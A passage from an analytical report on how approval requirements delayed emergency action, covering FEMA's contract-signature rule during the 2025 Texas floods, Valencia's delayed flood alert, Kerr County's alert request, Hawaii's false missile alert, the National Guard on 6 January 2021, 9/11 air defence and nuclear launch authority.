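| Crisis counselling, Missouri | 12 August | 19 August | Pending | 27+ days | 20+ days |

Puerto Rico's request had waited longest, but most of that wait delayed nothing if FEMA's date was right. Counselling for the Kentucky storms, which had struck in February, was already late for other reasons by August, and waiting for approval added at least another three and a half weeks. Other requests were to reimburse contractors for inspections they had already finished. Those waits strained the contractors' finances and might have discouraged them from working for FEMA again, but they didn't hold up the inspections.

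The minority staff opposed the rule, and their count of 1,034 depends on a broad definition of delay. One of their 29 examples is a request from Oklahoma that took six days, one day longer than the minimum in Noem's memo. They chose the examples themselves, had no comparable tracker from before the rule, and worked with some incomplete entries. A request from Kentucky lacked both its submission date and the name of the disaster. They also counted verbal approvals, so an unrecorded approval would look like a pending request.

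The most important missing comparison is with how long approvals took without the extra review. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DHS Secretary Touts New Contract Review Policy* (2026), a former senior official said that FEMA contract approvals typically took two or three days and that the extra review doubled or tripled that time. The total would then be four to nine days, well short of three weeks. The official may have had simpler contracts in mind, but the gap is a reason not to attribute every day in the tracker to Noem's signature. Still, the department could have answered the leak with complete figures, and according to the staff it had not substantively answered the senators' questions about review times.

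### Two requests during the Texas floods

Flash floods struck central Texas on Friday 4 July 2025 and killed more than 130 people. The spending rule applied to the help FEMA wanted to send afterwards, but it did not affect the local warnings in Kerr County.

FEMA pays private companies to staff the telephone lines on which survivors apply for aid, and renews their funding every 30 days. The renewal request reached the department on 3 July, before the flood. The funding lapsed on 5 July, and Noem approved the renewal on 10 July. The first two days of the wait did no harm because the earlier funding still covered staff, but the other five fell in the week when survivors most needed to call.

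NPR's *Federal records contradict what FEMA leader told Congress about Texas flood response* (2025) used FEMA's own call logs to show that its call centres answered just over 15,000 of about 55,000 calls, or 27%, from 6 to 10 July. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, they had answered 50% to 70%. At that rate, they would have answered roughly 12,500 to 23,500 more calls in Texas, though some of these were probably repeat calls from the same people. A FEMA spokesperson maintained that the centres had responded to every caller, which the logs contradict.

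David Richardson, FEMA's acting head, sent Noem a memo about the call centres on 10 July, and she approved the money late the same day. The request may therefore have spent nearly all of its seven days with other people in the chain, though NPR could not establish when Noem or Richardson had learned of the lapse. Under earlier administrations, FEMA's head could approve large expenditures without the secretary, so the rule had added at least the approval steps above him.

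Unnamed officials told CNN that FEMA would once have moved search-and-rescue teams closer to the disaster before anyone asked for them. This time the teams needed Noem's approval, which came on Monday 7 July, more than 72 hours after the flooding began. The tracker confirms the approval date. KSAT (2025), a San Antonio television station, repeated CNN's report that the teams arrived on Tuesday evening and could not start work until Wednesday morning.

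Those 72 hours began with the flood, however, when FEMA was not yet ready to send anyone. *As Texas Flooded, Key Staff Say FEMA’s Leader Could Not Be Reached*, the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a Washington Post investigation, says staff prepared the crews on Saturday afternoon but then could not reach Richardson, whom they needed in order to deploy them. If that is right, the wait for permission took up about two of the five days between the flood and the start of work. Preparation took more than a day before that, and travel took about a day after it. Part of the two days may have been spent trying to find Richardson.

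Richardson's account has changed. When he left FEMA in November 2025, Associated Press' *FEMA acting chief David Richardson departs after 6 months on the job* (2025) reported that he had denied the rule slowed the response in Texas. In September 2026, while promoting a book about the floods, he said more in ABC News' *Former FEMA administrator speaks out about Kristi Noem's downfall, deadly Texas flooding* (2026). He called the rule "another layer of bureaucracy" and said he had eventually "overrode DHS headquarters and sent the support anyhow". He thought the rule was well intentioned and insisted that Texas got what it needed. FEMA already had a team in Denton, Texas, and could use the Coast Guard, and he said the search-and-rescue teams had to go there to recover bodies.

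If he sent the teams before Noem signed on Monday, the authorization delay was shorter than two days. But he did not say which support he sent or when, and "eventually" suggests that he had waited first. The 72 hours are best read as the time from the flood to a signature, which is longer than anyone waited for it. It is unknown whether the delay caused any deaths. If nobody was left to rescue by Saturday, it caused no deaths, although FEMA could not have known that then.

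His account does not match what happened at the call centres, where he did not override anyone and, according to his own memo of 10 July, 20% of calls were answered.

### What the signature was supposed to prevent

Noem defended the rule as a check on fraud. She told a House hearing in March 2026 that she had found "incredible fraud and inefficiencies and theft" in government contracting, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers criticize Kristi Noem over delayed FEMA decisions*. The review could justify some delay if it stopped enough bad contracts.

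The evidence that the rule saved money is thin. A department spokeswoman told POGO that Noem had saved taxpayers more than $13.2 billion in her first seven months, but the rule did not exist for more than half of that time. Lewandowski put the savings from the rule at $15 billion for 2025. Neither identified the contracts that Noem had refused to sign. GAO, the congressional auditor, found in *DHS Contracts* (2026) that the savings the department reported from cancelling contracts would not fully materialize. Cancelling a contract is different from refusing to sign one, so this finding does not show whether the rule saved money, but it is a reason for caution about the department's totals.

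The department also denied that the review was slow. It said that Noem reviewed all contracts within 24 hours, and Lewandowski told Axios that they spent no more than 48 hours on her desk, after other reviews. Both claims could be true alongside the tracker's three-week average, which was measured from when FEMA submitted the request. That average includes the earlier reviews, which also delay money to counties.

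E&E News found that FEMA's own data contradicted Noem's claim that the agency was paying out money twice as fast as ever. At the March hearing she also said that her review did not cover grants, although her directive had named them. NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, obtained documents showing that on 31 December 2025 her office held $1.3 billion in requests for disaster-prevention grants, all approved by FEMA's regional offices. Kevin Kiley, a California congressman and fellow Republican, told her at the hearing that a $2.5 million grant for his district had been waiting for her signature since June.

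Some offices in the department seem to have avoided the review by pricing contracts just below the limit. POGO found 11 awards between $99,999 and $99,999.99 from August 2025 onwards, compared with seven in the almost ten years before. The department called them routine. The 11 awards were worth about $1.1 million in total, and none came from FEMA, whose debris and housing contracts are too large to price that way.

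### After the repeal

About $2.2 billion in recovery and prevention money was awaiting the department's approval on the day Mullin ended the rule, according to FEMA data described in the Associated Press' *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process* (2026). Nine days later, NPR's *Communities are waiting on billions in disaster funding from the Trump administration* (2026) reported that FEMA owed communities almost $10 billion in total. If the two figures are comparable, less than a quarter of the unpaid money was awaiting that approval.

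The department could also move money quickly while the rule was in force. FEMA released more than $5 billion in a single week of February 2026, some of it for disasters over 15 years old (Frank and Scholtes, 2026, *FEMA allots $5B in disaster aid*). Evidently, the secretary's office could approve spending faster than it had in the summer of 2025.

Payments followed the repeal. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina credited Mullin with $134 million for the west of his state within two weeks, and FEMA released another $260 million to North Carolina on 23 April, according to WHQR's *FEMA works to clear “backlog” of reimbursements for NC, releases $260 million* (2026). But a budget dispute had kept the department shut down since 14 February, and FEMA's disaster fund was running out. By the end of April it had fallen below $3 billion, and FEMA paused new reimbursements to governments to save cash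 for emergencies, according to Newsmax's *FEMA Disaster Fund Drops Below $3 Billion Trigger* (2026). Comparing payments before and after 1 April would therefore mix the effect of the repeal with that of a shortage of money.

Staff losses also make the rule's effect harder to isolate, since FEMA lost more than 2,400 employees in 2025. Five months after the repeal, employees said recovery offices were still short of people and struggling to pay out long-delayed money, according to NPR's *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (2026). No public audit appears to have measured approval times since the rule ended. A second tracker covering the same kinds of request would be more useful for measuring them than the payment totals.

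Mullin's repeal, like the 2006 reform, kept the requirement for a presidential declaration. An Associated Press analysis found that Trump was taking longer to approve disaster aid, according to Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026). Before Katrina, Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana on the same day the governor asked for it.

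## Why do public warnings wait for permission?

A public warning is easier to time than a disaster contract because nobody has to hire contractors or wait for trucks. Sending a written message to every phone in a region takes a few minutes. Nearly all the remaining time is spent finding out what is happening and deciding what to tell people. Records of that time exist for the floods in Valencia in 2024 and Texas in 2025. The false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018 is the opposite case, because one employee could warn the whole state alone.

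### Three hours in Valencia

Floods on 29 October 2024 killed 234 people in the province of Valencia. The regional government could warn the public through ES-Alert, which sends a message to every mobile phone in a chosen area. The government sent its first message at 20:11.

Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, an investigating judge in the flooded town of Catarroja, has been reconstructing the hours before that. A Spanish investigating judge gathers evidence before any trial, so the findings in her orders are provisional. She is investigating Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister for justice and the interior, and Pradas's deputy, Emilio Argüeso. They were still the only two people under investigation on 4 December 2026, according to Infobae's *El alcalde de Massanassa dice a la jueza de dana* (2026). Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026) reported that the region's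 high court has twice refused to investigate Carlos Mazón, the regional president at the time, and that the judge has extended her inquiry to April 2027.

Most of the times below are in the judge's orders of April and May 2026. El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cerca a Pradas* covered the first order, and Ferrer of the news agency EFE covered the second. The region's emergency committee met at 17:00.

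| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| About 17:20 | Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies, has raised the idea of a mass alert | – |
| 17:45 | Suárez reads out a text telling people to go to high areas immediately | 25 |
| 18:00 | Pradas suspends the meeting to think about the options | 15 |
| 18:38 | A technician emails a new draft telling people to stay at home | 38 |
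| 19:08 | The draft changes from "stay at home" to "avoid travel" | 30 |
| 20:11 | A technician sends the message | 63 |

The technician, working from home, needed 2 minutes and 36 seconds to cancel an earlier version of the message, then validate and send the final one. That was about 1.5% of the 171 minutes after Suárez raised the idea. The judge found no technical reason for the delay, and the region did not need the national government's permission.

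But not all of the 171 minutes was authorization delay, because the committee was at first worried about the wrong river. Ara's *Salomé Pradas and the Fire Chief stopped the ES-Alert dispatch* reported from Suárez's testimony that his alert text concerned the Forata dam on the river Magro, which engineers feared might fail. Most of the victims died in the flood from the Poyo ravine, which his alert would not have covered. The emergency line received 2,438 calls between 17:00 and 18:00, but its overwhelmed technicians did not tell their superiors that the ravine was overflowing.

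News of the Poyo reached officials later. The river authority emailed a warning at 18:43. At about 18:45 a major in the army's emergency unit told Suárez that the ravine had trapped some of his soldiers, and by 19:00 videos of it were circulating in the meeting room, according to Levante-EMV's *La jueza de la dana constata que el Cecopi conoció las inundaciones*. For towns along the Magro, a warning that was already written waited 146 minutes. Towns along the Poyo waited between 71 and 88 minutes after officials had the information. The delay before that came from missing information.

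### What the committee was waiting for

The first objection was fear of panic. José Miguel Basset, who led the provincial fire service, worried that people would flee their towns and get trapped on the roads, and he wanted a specialist to write the text. Suárez testified that these doubts stopped his 17:45 message. In Ara's *The fire chief during the DANA storm admits he raised doubts*, Basset admitted the doubts but denied that they had delayed the warning by more than ten minutes. He said he had proposed a milder text at 18:13 and found the delay after that incomprehensible. His text came 28 minutes after Suárez's, although Pradas had suspended the meeting for part of that time. It asked people only to follow the news and watch for further alerts.

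Basset's fear had some basis, since some people did die in their cars. "High areas" could mean a hill outside town. Suárez says he meant upper floors, and a couple of words telling people to go upstairs would have met much of Basset's objection.

At 18:38 the text was ready and a technician had entered it into the system. By Suárez's account, Pradas, Argüeso and a third senior official then stopped the process because they thought the mayors of the affected towns should be told first. The message therefore had to wait for calls to mayors who would have received it on their own phones. It is unclear how many calls followed. The mayor of Carlet, a town on the Magro, testified that the emergency centre never phoned and sent its alerts by fax, according to Levante-EMV's *La alcaldesa de Carlet cree que la visita de Pradas* (2026).

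Once officials knew about the Poyo, they had to widen the alert area and rewrite the text. Pradas also had legal doubts, because she thought "stay at home" sounded like an order and recalled the constitutional questions that confinement had raised during the covid pandemic. Suárez told her that she could order it. She said she needed to consult someone and kept leaving the room. The judge's April order mentioned oral consultations with the regional government's lawyers. By May the lawyers had supplied a report, from which the judge concluded that Pradas had not consulted them directly, and nobody has established whom she called.

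José Manuel Cuenca, Mazón's chief of staff, was meanwhile urging her not to confine the province. He says his messages were not binding orders. In October 2026 the judge wrote that the reason for dropping "stay at home" was still unknown, according to Infobae's *La jueza de la dana asegura que Pradas y Argüeso podrían haber* (2026). The judge thought the legal worry made no sense, because a warning violates nobody's rights.

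The best-known cause of the delay, correcting the warning's Valencian text, probably mattered least. Pradas and Vicent Mompó, the president of the provincial council, replaced "tipus" with "tipo" and removed the accent from "València", which those responsible said took only a few minutes. Pradas then photographed the screen and told the technician to go ahead.

The delay cannot be divided precisely among its causes, because several overlapped after 19:00 and the witnesses disagree. But no rule required most of these consultations. Under the flood plan, Pradas was the sole commander at the emergency level then in force, so only her approval was needed. The judge found that she realized this late. Until then she behaved as if the fire chief, the lawyers, the mayors and perhaps the president's office all had to be satisfied, so a decision she could have made alone waited for several approvals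 in turn. Reducing the number of approvals required by law would not have helped, because only one was required.

Pradas disputes much of this. In a television interview after the flood, she said that a technician had told officials about the alert system at 20:00, which the judge calls untrue. She has also said that the content was entirely up to technicians, but a video from 18:59 shows her dictating part of it. Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana unirá a la causa la transcripción* (2026) describes the more detailed account she gave Congress on 28 September 2026. Holding up a handwritten sheet with the texts of both alerts sent that evening, she said a technician had confirmed that she gave it to him at 19:45. If so, the wording was largely settled 26 minutes before the first message went out. That would mean the argument over the text was shorter, but most of those 26 minutes would still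 be unexplained. She and the regional government also blame national agencies for not supplying information.

### Whether an earlier message would have helped

The deadline differed from town to town. In Massanassa, where 12 people died, the mayor testified that the flooding began at 18:30 and that the whole town was under water by 20:11. An alert at 17:45 would have given residents 45 minutes' warning. At 19:00 it would have reached people already in the flood, though some could still have gone upstairs. Catarroja posted its own notice on social media at 19:00, and its mayor told the judge that the regional alert "was not useful" when it came, according to Europa Press' *La alcaldesa de Catarroja tacha de inútil el ES-Alert del 29O*. The mayor of Benetússer said that an earlier alert would have saved lives, according to RTVE's *La alcaldesa de Benetússer asegura que "si el Es-Alert hubiera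 llegado antes* (2026).

In La Torre, on the edge of the city of Valencia, the wording may have mattered more than the delay. The judge thinks that a message telling people to go to upper floors could have saved lives there if sent any time before 20:57. The 20:11 alert was early enough for that, but it told people only to avoid travel. It did not warn them against going down to a garage or staying on the ground floor, and people in La Torre died in both places. A second alert, at 20:57, told people to stay at home and go upstairs. In Sah and Stiglitz's theory, approvers either pass a proposal or reject it. Here they passed it after removing the advice that made it useful, so asking more people weakened the warning as well as delaying it.

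### The mayor of Carlet

Carlet, a town of 16,500 people, lies downstream of the Forata dam. Its mayor, Laura Sáez, had much the same information about the dam as the committee did. She belonged to the same party as Pradas, who had visited the town hall that afternoon. Sáez had been phoning the president of the river authority since midday, and she acted when he told her that the dam was about to release much more water.

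According to Levante-EMV's *Carlet* (2025), the town closed its bridge at 18:00 and took sandbags to the houses near the river at 18:15. At 18:30 the police began telling riverside residents to leave the ground floor and go upstairs. Europa Press' *La alcaldesa de Carlet dice que a partir de las 17* reported that the mayor, Sáez, told the court these measures began earlier, at about 17:00, and that the official fax about the dam came afterwards. Marco (2026), in *Una alcaldesa del PP presume ante la jueza de haber alertado*, puts her warning an hour and a half before the regional one, which did not recommend going upstairs.

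Nobody died in Carlet, but that doesn't prove her warning saved anyone, since most of the deaths were along the Poyo and Carlet is on another river. She also had an easier decision than Pradas, because she could see the water and a false alarm would only have sent people on a few streets upstairs for an evening. Still, the comparison weakens the claim that officials lacked the information to warn people below the dam. In Carlet, one person made the decision and police cars with loudspeakers gave the warning, which started 101 minutes before the phone alert.

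### A request to the supervisor in Texas

In Kerr County, Texas, the formal need for approval is clearer, but how much time it took is harder to measure. The county used CodeRED, which sends alerts to people who have signed up. At 4:22 a.m. on 4 July 2025, a volunteer firefighter radioed to ask for a CodeRED message telling residents of Hunt, a riverside community, to find higher ground or stay at home. The dispatcher answered, "We have to get that approved with our supervisor," in a recording described in CBS News' *Some Texas flood alerts were delayed as officials waited for authorization*.

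Accounts of when the first local alert went out differ by more than five hours.

| First alert | Basis | Wait after the request |
|---|---|---|
| 4:40 a.m. | Records obtained by the Texas Tribune | 18 minutes |
| 5:01 or 5:02 a.m. | The sheriff's testimony; city records | 39 or 40 minutes |
| 5:34 a.m. | The earliest alert in records KSAT had seen | 72 minutes |
| 10:04 a.m. | An unnamed source, about some residents | 5 hours 42 minutes |

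The last time comes from an early report, KSAT's *Source*. It cannot be the time of the first alert, because residents had screenshots of one from about 5:30. KSAT's *flood timeline alerts emergency response and pivotal moments in july 4 tragedy* (2025) compares the sheriff's time with the station's own records. City records show when Kerrville's police chief received the message, according to The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials’ messages show lack of information*. Texas Public Radio's *Texts among officials show confusion about missing campers during July 4 floods* (2026) later gave the 4:40 time and the number of users reached, 1,113. Both reports quote almost the same text, so the system may have taken time to deliver one message, or the county may have sent it more than once. A wait of 18 to 40 minutes looks most likely.

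It is unclear how much of that time the supervisor's decision took. The county has not publicly established who approved the alert. John David Trolinger, its former IT director, said alerts needed the sheriff's approval when he worked there, but he retired six years before the flood. KXAN's *As Kerr County leaders avoid alert questions, new audio surfaces* noted that Sheriff Larry Leitha told reporters sending an alert was "not that easy", although the county's website promised notification "in a matter of minutes". Leitha also told lawmakers that his team of two had been "very busy", according to KPRC's *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025). The request may therefore have waited behind rescue calls for part of that time, with nobody considering whether to refuse it.

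The request also came late, at 4:22, 90 minutes after the first emergency call about the flood at 2:52. By 3:57 a caller from Camp Mystic, a summer camp on the river, was reporting that water was filling the cabins. At about 4:00 the river at Hunt reached the level forecasters class as major flooding. Even instant approval of the request would have been too late for many people upstream. It could have done more for people downstream, since the river did not peak in Kerrville until about 6:45.

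During those 90 minutes, the county officials responsible for deciding whether to warn people were not on duty. County Judge Rob Kelly, the county's chief executive, was at a lake house near Austin, and the emergency coordinator was ill and asleep. The county's plan provided substitutes for both, but substitutes shorten a wait only if someone has told them they are on call. KSAT's *A year after deadly floods, Texas lawmakers haven’t addressed training* (2026) quotes a state legislative investigation's finding that the coordinator had "no delegate at the watch".

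Forecasters at the National Weather Service also struggled to reach county officials, but they did not need the county's consent to issue warnings. They phoned the coordinator and the sheriff's office repeatedly between 3:38 and 4:42 without success, according to a federal audit described in Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* (2026). At 4:03 they raised their alert to a flash flood emergency, the highest level, without the confirmation from the ground that they wanted. Their first warning, at 1:14, had gone to phones automatically. The county's approval rule therefore delayed one of several warnings, but the delayed warning was the one that named Hunt and the road along the river.

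### One employee and a missile that did not exist

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. Hawaii's emergency management agency had been running a drill at a change of shift, and a supervisor had played a recording that included the words of a real alert. One employee took the drill for a real attack, chose the live alert instead of the test and clicked to confirm. The software did not require a second person to approve the alert.

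After investigating, the Federal Communications Commission reported that other officers who heard the recording understood it was an exercise. If a colleague's approval had been required, that colleague would probably have refused.

The correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The military had confirmed within about three minutes that nobody had launched a missile, and the agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20. But the agency had no prepared message for withdrawing an alert and had to work out how to send one. Officials also consulted FEMA before sending the correction, though FEMA said afterwards that the state had not needed its approval. As in Valencia, officials spent part of the emergency asking about authority they already had.

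Some caution was reasonable, because a mistaken all-clear during a real attack would bring people out of shelter. But after the military confirmed there was no attack, further checks could prevent very little, while people kept hiding in bathtubs and storm drains and phoning their families to say goodbye.

The agency then required two people to approve every alert, including tests, and prepared a cancellation message. The state had told residents that they might have only 12 to 15 minutes between a real warning and impact. Getting the second approval would take perhaps a minute if the other officer was at the next desk, but it could take most of the available time if that officer had left the room.

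## How long did permission take when public order or national defence was at stake?

A second officer in the same room can approve a warning in about a minute, but sending soldiers into a crowd of citizens requires more approvals. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump broke into the US Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. The commander of the District of Columbia's National Guard waited three hours and 19 minutes for permission to send troops from an armory 1.2 miles away. Air defenders had only minutes to respond on 11 September 2001, as would a president who learned of an incoming nuclear attack.

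### The chain of approval at the Capitol

Steven Sund, the chief of the Capitol Police, could not request the Guard without approval from the Capitol Police Board, whose members include the sergeants at arms, who head security for the House and the Senate. The request then went to the Pentagon. The District has no governor, so its Guard answers to the president, who has delegated control to the Secretary of Defense and through him to the Secretary of the Army. Major General William Walker, the Guard's commander, therefore needed an order from Ryan McCarthy, the Army secretary. McCarthy sought approval from Christopher Miller, the acting defense secretary.

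The Pentagon's part of this chain had worked quickly during the protests of summer 2020, when McCarthy came to the armory every day and gave orders orally, according to the January 6th Select Committee's *DC National Guard Preparation for and Response to January 6th*, an appendix to its final report. But one helicopter pilot believed that his mission was to fly low and loud to deter looters, and the Army blamed poor procedures. McCarthy decided that next time he would want an explicit plan before soldiers took on a new task. Before 6 January, Miller also feared that Trump would use the military for political ends, and both men worried about how troops near the Capitol would look while Congress certified the election.

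Washington's mayor asked for soldiers to help with traffic and crowds that day, and the approval came with conditions. Soldiers could not carry batons or physically confront protesters without Miller's personal authorization, and McCarthy had to receive a plan before anyone used the quick reaction force of 40. Walker told Congress that he needed permission even to move soldiers from one traffic post to another, a restriction he had not seen in 19 years.

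### Where the three hours and 19 minutes went

Sund phoned Walker for help at 1:49 p.m., and Walker says he received the order to go at 5:08. The times below come from the Committee on House Administration's *National Guard Timeline*, except the 4:32 time for Miller's approval, which comes from the Pentagon.

| Interval (p.m.) | Minutes | What the Guard was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 1:49 to 2:10 | 21 | The Capitol Police Board's approval |
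| 2:10 to 3:04 | 54 | Miller's approval to mobilize |
| 3:04 to 4:32 | 88 | A plan, and Miller's approval to redeploy troops to the Capitol |
| 4:32 to 5:08 | 36 | Someone to pass the order to Walker |

After that, the troops took 47 minutes to reach the Capitol, including a stop for the Capitol Police to swear them in.

Sund reports a longer wait for the Board, 71 minutes from when he says he asked Paul Irving, the House sergeant at arms, for the Guard at 12:57 or 12:58. Irving remembers a call shortly before 1:30 in which Sund said only that he might make a request. Irving says the Board agreed as soon as Sund formally asked, after 2 p.m. Phone records cited by Sund's successor support the earlier call time, according to Just Security's *The Official and Unofficial Timeline of Defense Department Actions on January 6*, but they don't show what Sund asked for.

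The Board's last 21 minutes may have added little delay, because Sund had by then phoned Walker without its approval. Walker had immediately phoned Army leaders, who could have started deciding while the Board was still deciding. If Sund's account is right, the 51 minutes before he phoned Walker delayed help more. The city's police, whom he also asked for help at 12:58, came at once.

During the next wait, Sund and city officials pleaded for troops on a conference call with Army generals. Several participants recall Lieutenant General Walter Piatt objecting to the "optics" of soldiers at the Capitol. Piatt doesn't recall using the word but agrees he said that sending the Guard was not his best military advice. The callers told him three times that he was denying their request, and he answered that he had no authority to approve or deny it. McCarthy had gone to Miller's office to get that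 authority.

Officials disagree about what Miller approved at 3:04. Robert Salesses, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that the order only called Guard members from their homes to the armory. By his account, the Guard still lacked permission to deploy for the next 88 minutes. The Committee on House Administration treats the order as permission to deploy immediately, and the 88 minutes as a delay in acting on it.

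McCarthy spent part of that time at the city's police headquarters, drawing up a plan with the mayor and the police chief. According to the committee's timeline, neither the Guard nor the Capitol Police took part in the planning. The Guard's commander on the ground, Colonel Craig Hunter, had already made a plan. At 2:12 he heard of possible gunfire at the Capitol and chose a place for his soldiers to assemble. He ordered the quick reaction force onto its bus, then drove to Capitol Police headquarters to arrange where the troops should go. By 2:50 he had at least 135 people ready.

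For 138 minutes, therefore, these soldiers had little left to do but wait. If permission had come at 1:49 and Hunter's preparations had taken the same 38 minutes, they could have left at about 2:27. On that estimate, authorization delay accounts for 161 of the 199 minutes. The estimate assumes that Hunter's plan was good enough. Army leaders would dispute that, since they argued that the soldiers on traffic duty had neither the equipment nor the organization to face a riot.

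They were wrong about the equipment, because Guard officers had quietly put riot gear in their vehicles, including the forbidden batons. The quick reaction force had also trained for a riot without telling McCarthy, who later agreed that knowing about the training could have sped up approval. The restrictions thus slowed the response both by requiring permission and by giving officers a reason to hide the preparations that would have made permission easier to give.

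The explanation for the last 36 minutes depends on whose account is right. The Pentagon's inspector general reported that McCarthy called Walker at 4:35 and again at 5:00 to tell him to deploy. At 4:47, between the two reported calls, McCarthy was announcing the Guard's mobilization at a televised press conference. Walker denies that either call took place. He says he learned of the approval at 5:08, when General James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, mentioned it on a video link. Either the Guard took half an hour to leave after receiving its order, or it was waiting for permission that had already been given.

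Walker believed that his superiors' two letters had removed a commander's usual freedom to save lives without asking permission. CNN (2022) reported that a Guard lieutenant recalled Walker asking whether they should deploy at once and resign the next day. Walker said he would have done so if not for the letters.

### Improper, intentional or just slow?

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Defense's Role, Responsibilities, and Actions* (2021), the Pentagon's internal review, found the leaders' actions "appropriate" and consistent with their responsibilities, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. It noted that the District's Guard is not an emergency response organization, and that military leaders are trained to plan an operation before sending troops into an uncertain situation. That is a reasonable defence of the officials, but troops can still arrive late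 when officials correctly follow a slow procedure.

Guard officers attacked the inspector general's report within weeks. Colonel Earl Matthews, who had listened to the conference call beside Walker, complained in *An Analysis of a Recent DoD Inspector General Investigation and Other Matters* (2021) that the report was inaccurate and imprecise, and objected to the word "protest" in its title. He was defending his own commander, but his complaint about accuracy later gained some support. In the Committee on House Administration's *DoD Inspector General Concealed January 6 Evidence* (2024), a Republican-led subcommittee said that witnesses had denied making statements the inspector general's report attributed to them. McCarthy testified that one of his staff had made the calls to Walker, according to a letter from the Select Subcommittee to Investigate the Remaining Questions Surrounding January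 6, 2021 (2026). The letter asks the inspector general to correct the report and says that nobody has produced tangible evidence of McCarthy's written plan.

The same House inquiry went further in a press release quoted in Legal Insurrection's *House Report*, claiming "irrefutable evidence" that the Pentagon had intentionally delayed the Guard. The January 6th Select Committee, of seven Democrats and two Republicans, had found no evidence of intent. *Guard Deployment Wasn't Intentionally Delayed on Jan. 6, House Committee Finds* (2022) reports that the committee attributed an "unnecessary and unacceptable" delay to military processes, institutional caution and the revised approval rules.

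The committee's explanation fits the evidence better. Officials imposed the restrictions deliberately and were reluctant to send troops, but neither fact shows that they wanted help to arrive late. McCarthy ran to get Miller's approval, which suggests he wasn't stalling. In their opening statements at *Three Years Later* (2024), a Committee on House Administration hearing with Guard witnesses, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat agreed on the length of the delay. The chairman blamed Army officials' concerns about soldiers at the Capitol, while the senior Democrat blamed the fear that Trump would misuse the military. Both could be right, since that fear would help explain the officials' concerns.

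In December 2021 Congress changed the law so that the chief of the Capitol Police can request the Guard in an emergency without the Board's prior approval. By Sund's account, this rule could have moved the request 51 minutes earlier, to about an hour and a quarter before the crowd entered the building. The law did not remove the need for the Pentagon's approvals, which took up most of the afternoon.

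### Air defence on 11 September

The 2001 procedure for sending fighters after a hijacked airliner also required a long chain of approvals. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report traces it from the air traffic controller to a supervisor, then through managers to Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) headquarters. A coordinator there would ask the Pentagon's command centre for an escort, and the centre would seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense. The order would then go down through NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace. The procedure assumed there would be time for all this and that the hijackers would not try to make the aircraft disappear.

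At about 8:38 a.m., controllers in Boston bypassed the chain of command and phoned NORAD's northeastern sector directly about American Airlines Flight 11, which hit the World Trade Center at 8:46. The sector's commander phoned his superior, Major General Larry Arnold, who told him to launch the fighters and get the authority later. The order went out at 8:46 and the fighters took off at 8:53. Even if the commander had given the order at 8:38 without seeking approval, and the pilots had needed the same seven minutes, they would have taken off about a minute before the impact and roughly 150 miles from New York, too late to intercept the plane.

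Waiting for permission mattered more for United Airlines Flight 93. At 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters, and the FAA's national command centre replied that people well above them had to decide. At 9:49 the command centre raised the question with headquarters, where officials were still discussing it several minutes later. The aircraft crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, after passengers fought the hijackers. Nobody at headquarters had asked the military for help in the 27 minutes between the controllers' question and the crash, and the military first heard of the hijacking at 10:07.

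Only the president or the Secretary of Defense could authorize shooting down an airliner. Vice President Cheney gave the authorization between about 10:10 and 10:15, when officials believed that Flight 93 was still approaching. He said that President Bush had approved it in an earlier phone call, but the commission found no documentary evidence of that call. The order went through the Pentagon and NORAD and reached the northeastern sector at 10:31. Officers there did not pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it.

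The order thus took 16 to 21 minutes to get from the vice president to the sector, and it never reached the pilots. The commission estimated that Flight 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if it had kept flying. After first hearing of the hijacking, the military would have had 6 to 16 minutes to find the aircraft, get permission, pass on the order and carry it out, when getting the order to the sector alone took at least 16 minutes.

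Other fighters, which took off from Andrews Air Force Base from 10:38, did have permission to shoot. The Secret Service had requested them outside the military chain of command, and Bush and Cheney later told the commission that they had not known about these flights. Bypassing the chain got the order to those pilots, but it meant that two groups of armed aircraft were flying over the same city under different rules.

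### One person decides on nuclear war

The United States has removed the chain of approval above the crews that launch nuclear weapons. According to a chairman's statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017), no general or defense secretary can order the use of these weapons, because the law puts the decision under political control. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose Cannons* that once a president decides to launch, the Pentagon's war room prepares a launch order with authentication and unlock codes and sends it directly to the commanders of the submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. By Blair's public estimates, land-based missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the decision.

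Several people must still act together to carry out a launch order. Each missile crew follows a two-key rule, and a launch requires any two of the five crews in a squadron. This prevents one rogue crew from starting a war and a few absent or unwilling officers from blocking a valid order. The crews check that the order is authentic, but nobody in the chain is responsible for judging whether it is wise.

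Speed matters most when enemy missiles are already in flight. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. Under the response times assumed in the earlier table of approval rules, getting approval from both of two officials would take 30 minutes on average. Officials with dedicated telephone lines should answer much faster, but even a short wait would use a large part of the time available.

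The president could also order a nuclear attack when nobody has attacked the United States, and most proposals for reform concern this case. In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) propose requiring the secretary of defense, or a delegate, to certify that such an order came from the president, and the attorney general, or a delegate, to certify that it was legal. Betts and Waxman do not estimate how many minutes this would add, but they answer the objection about lost time by exempting launches made under enemy attack.

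That answer is persuasive for a first strike planned over days, when waiting an hour would do little harm. It is weaker when a president believes an enemy is about to launch, because the proposal doesn't specify whether an expected attack counts as an attack. The exemption also depends on correct warnings. In November 1979 a training exercise on a NORAD computer looked like a real Soviet attack, and a similar error could remove the extra approvals just when they were needed.

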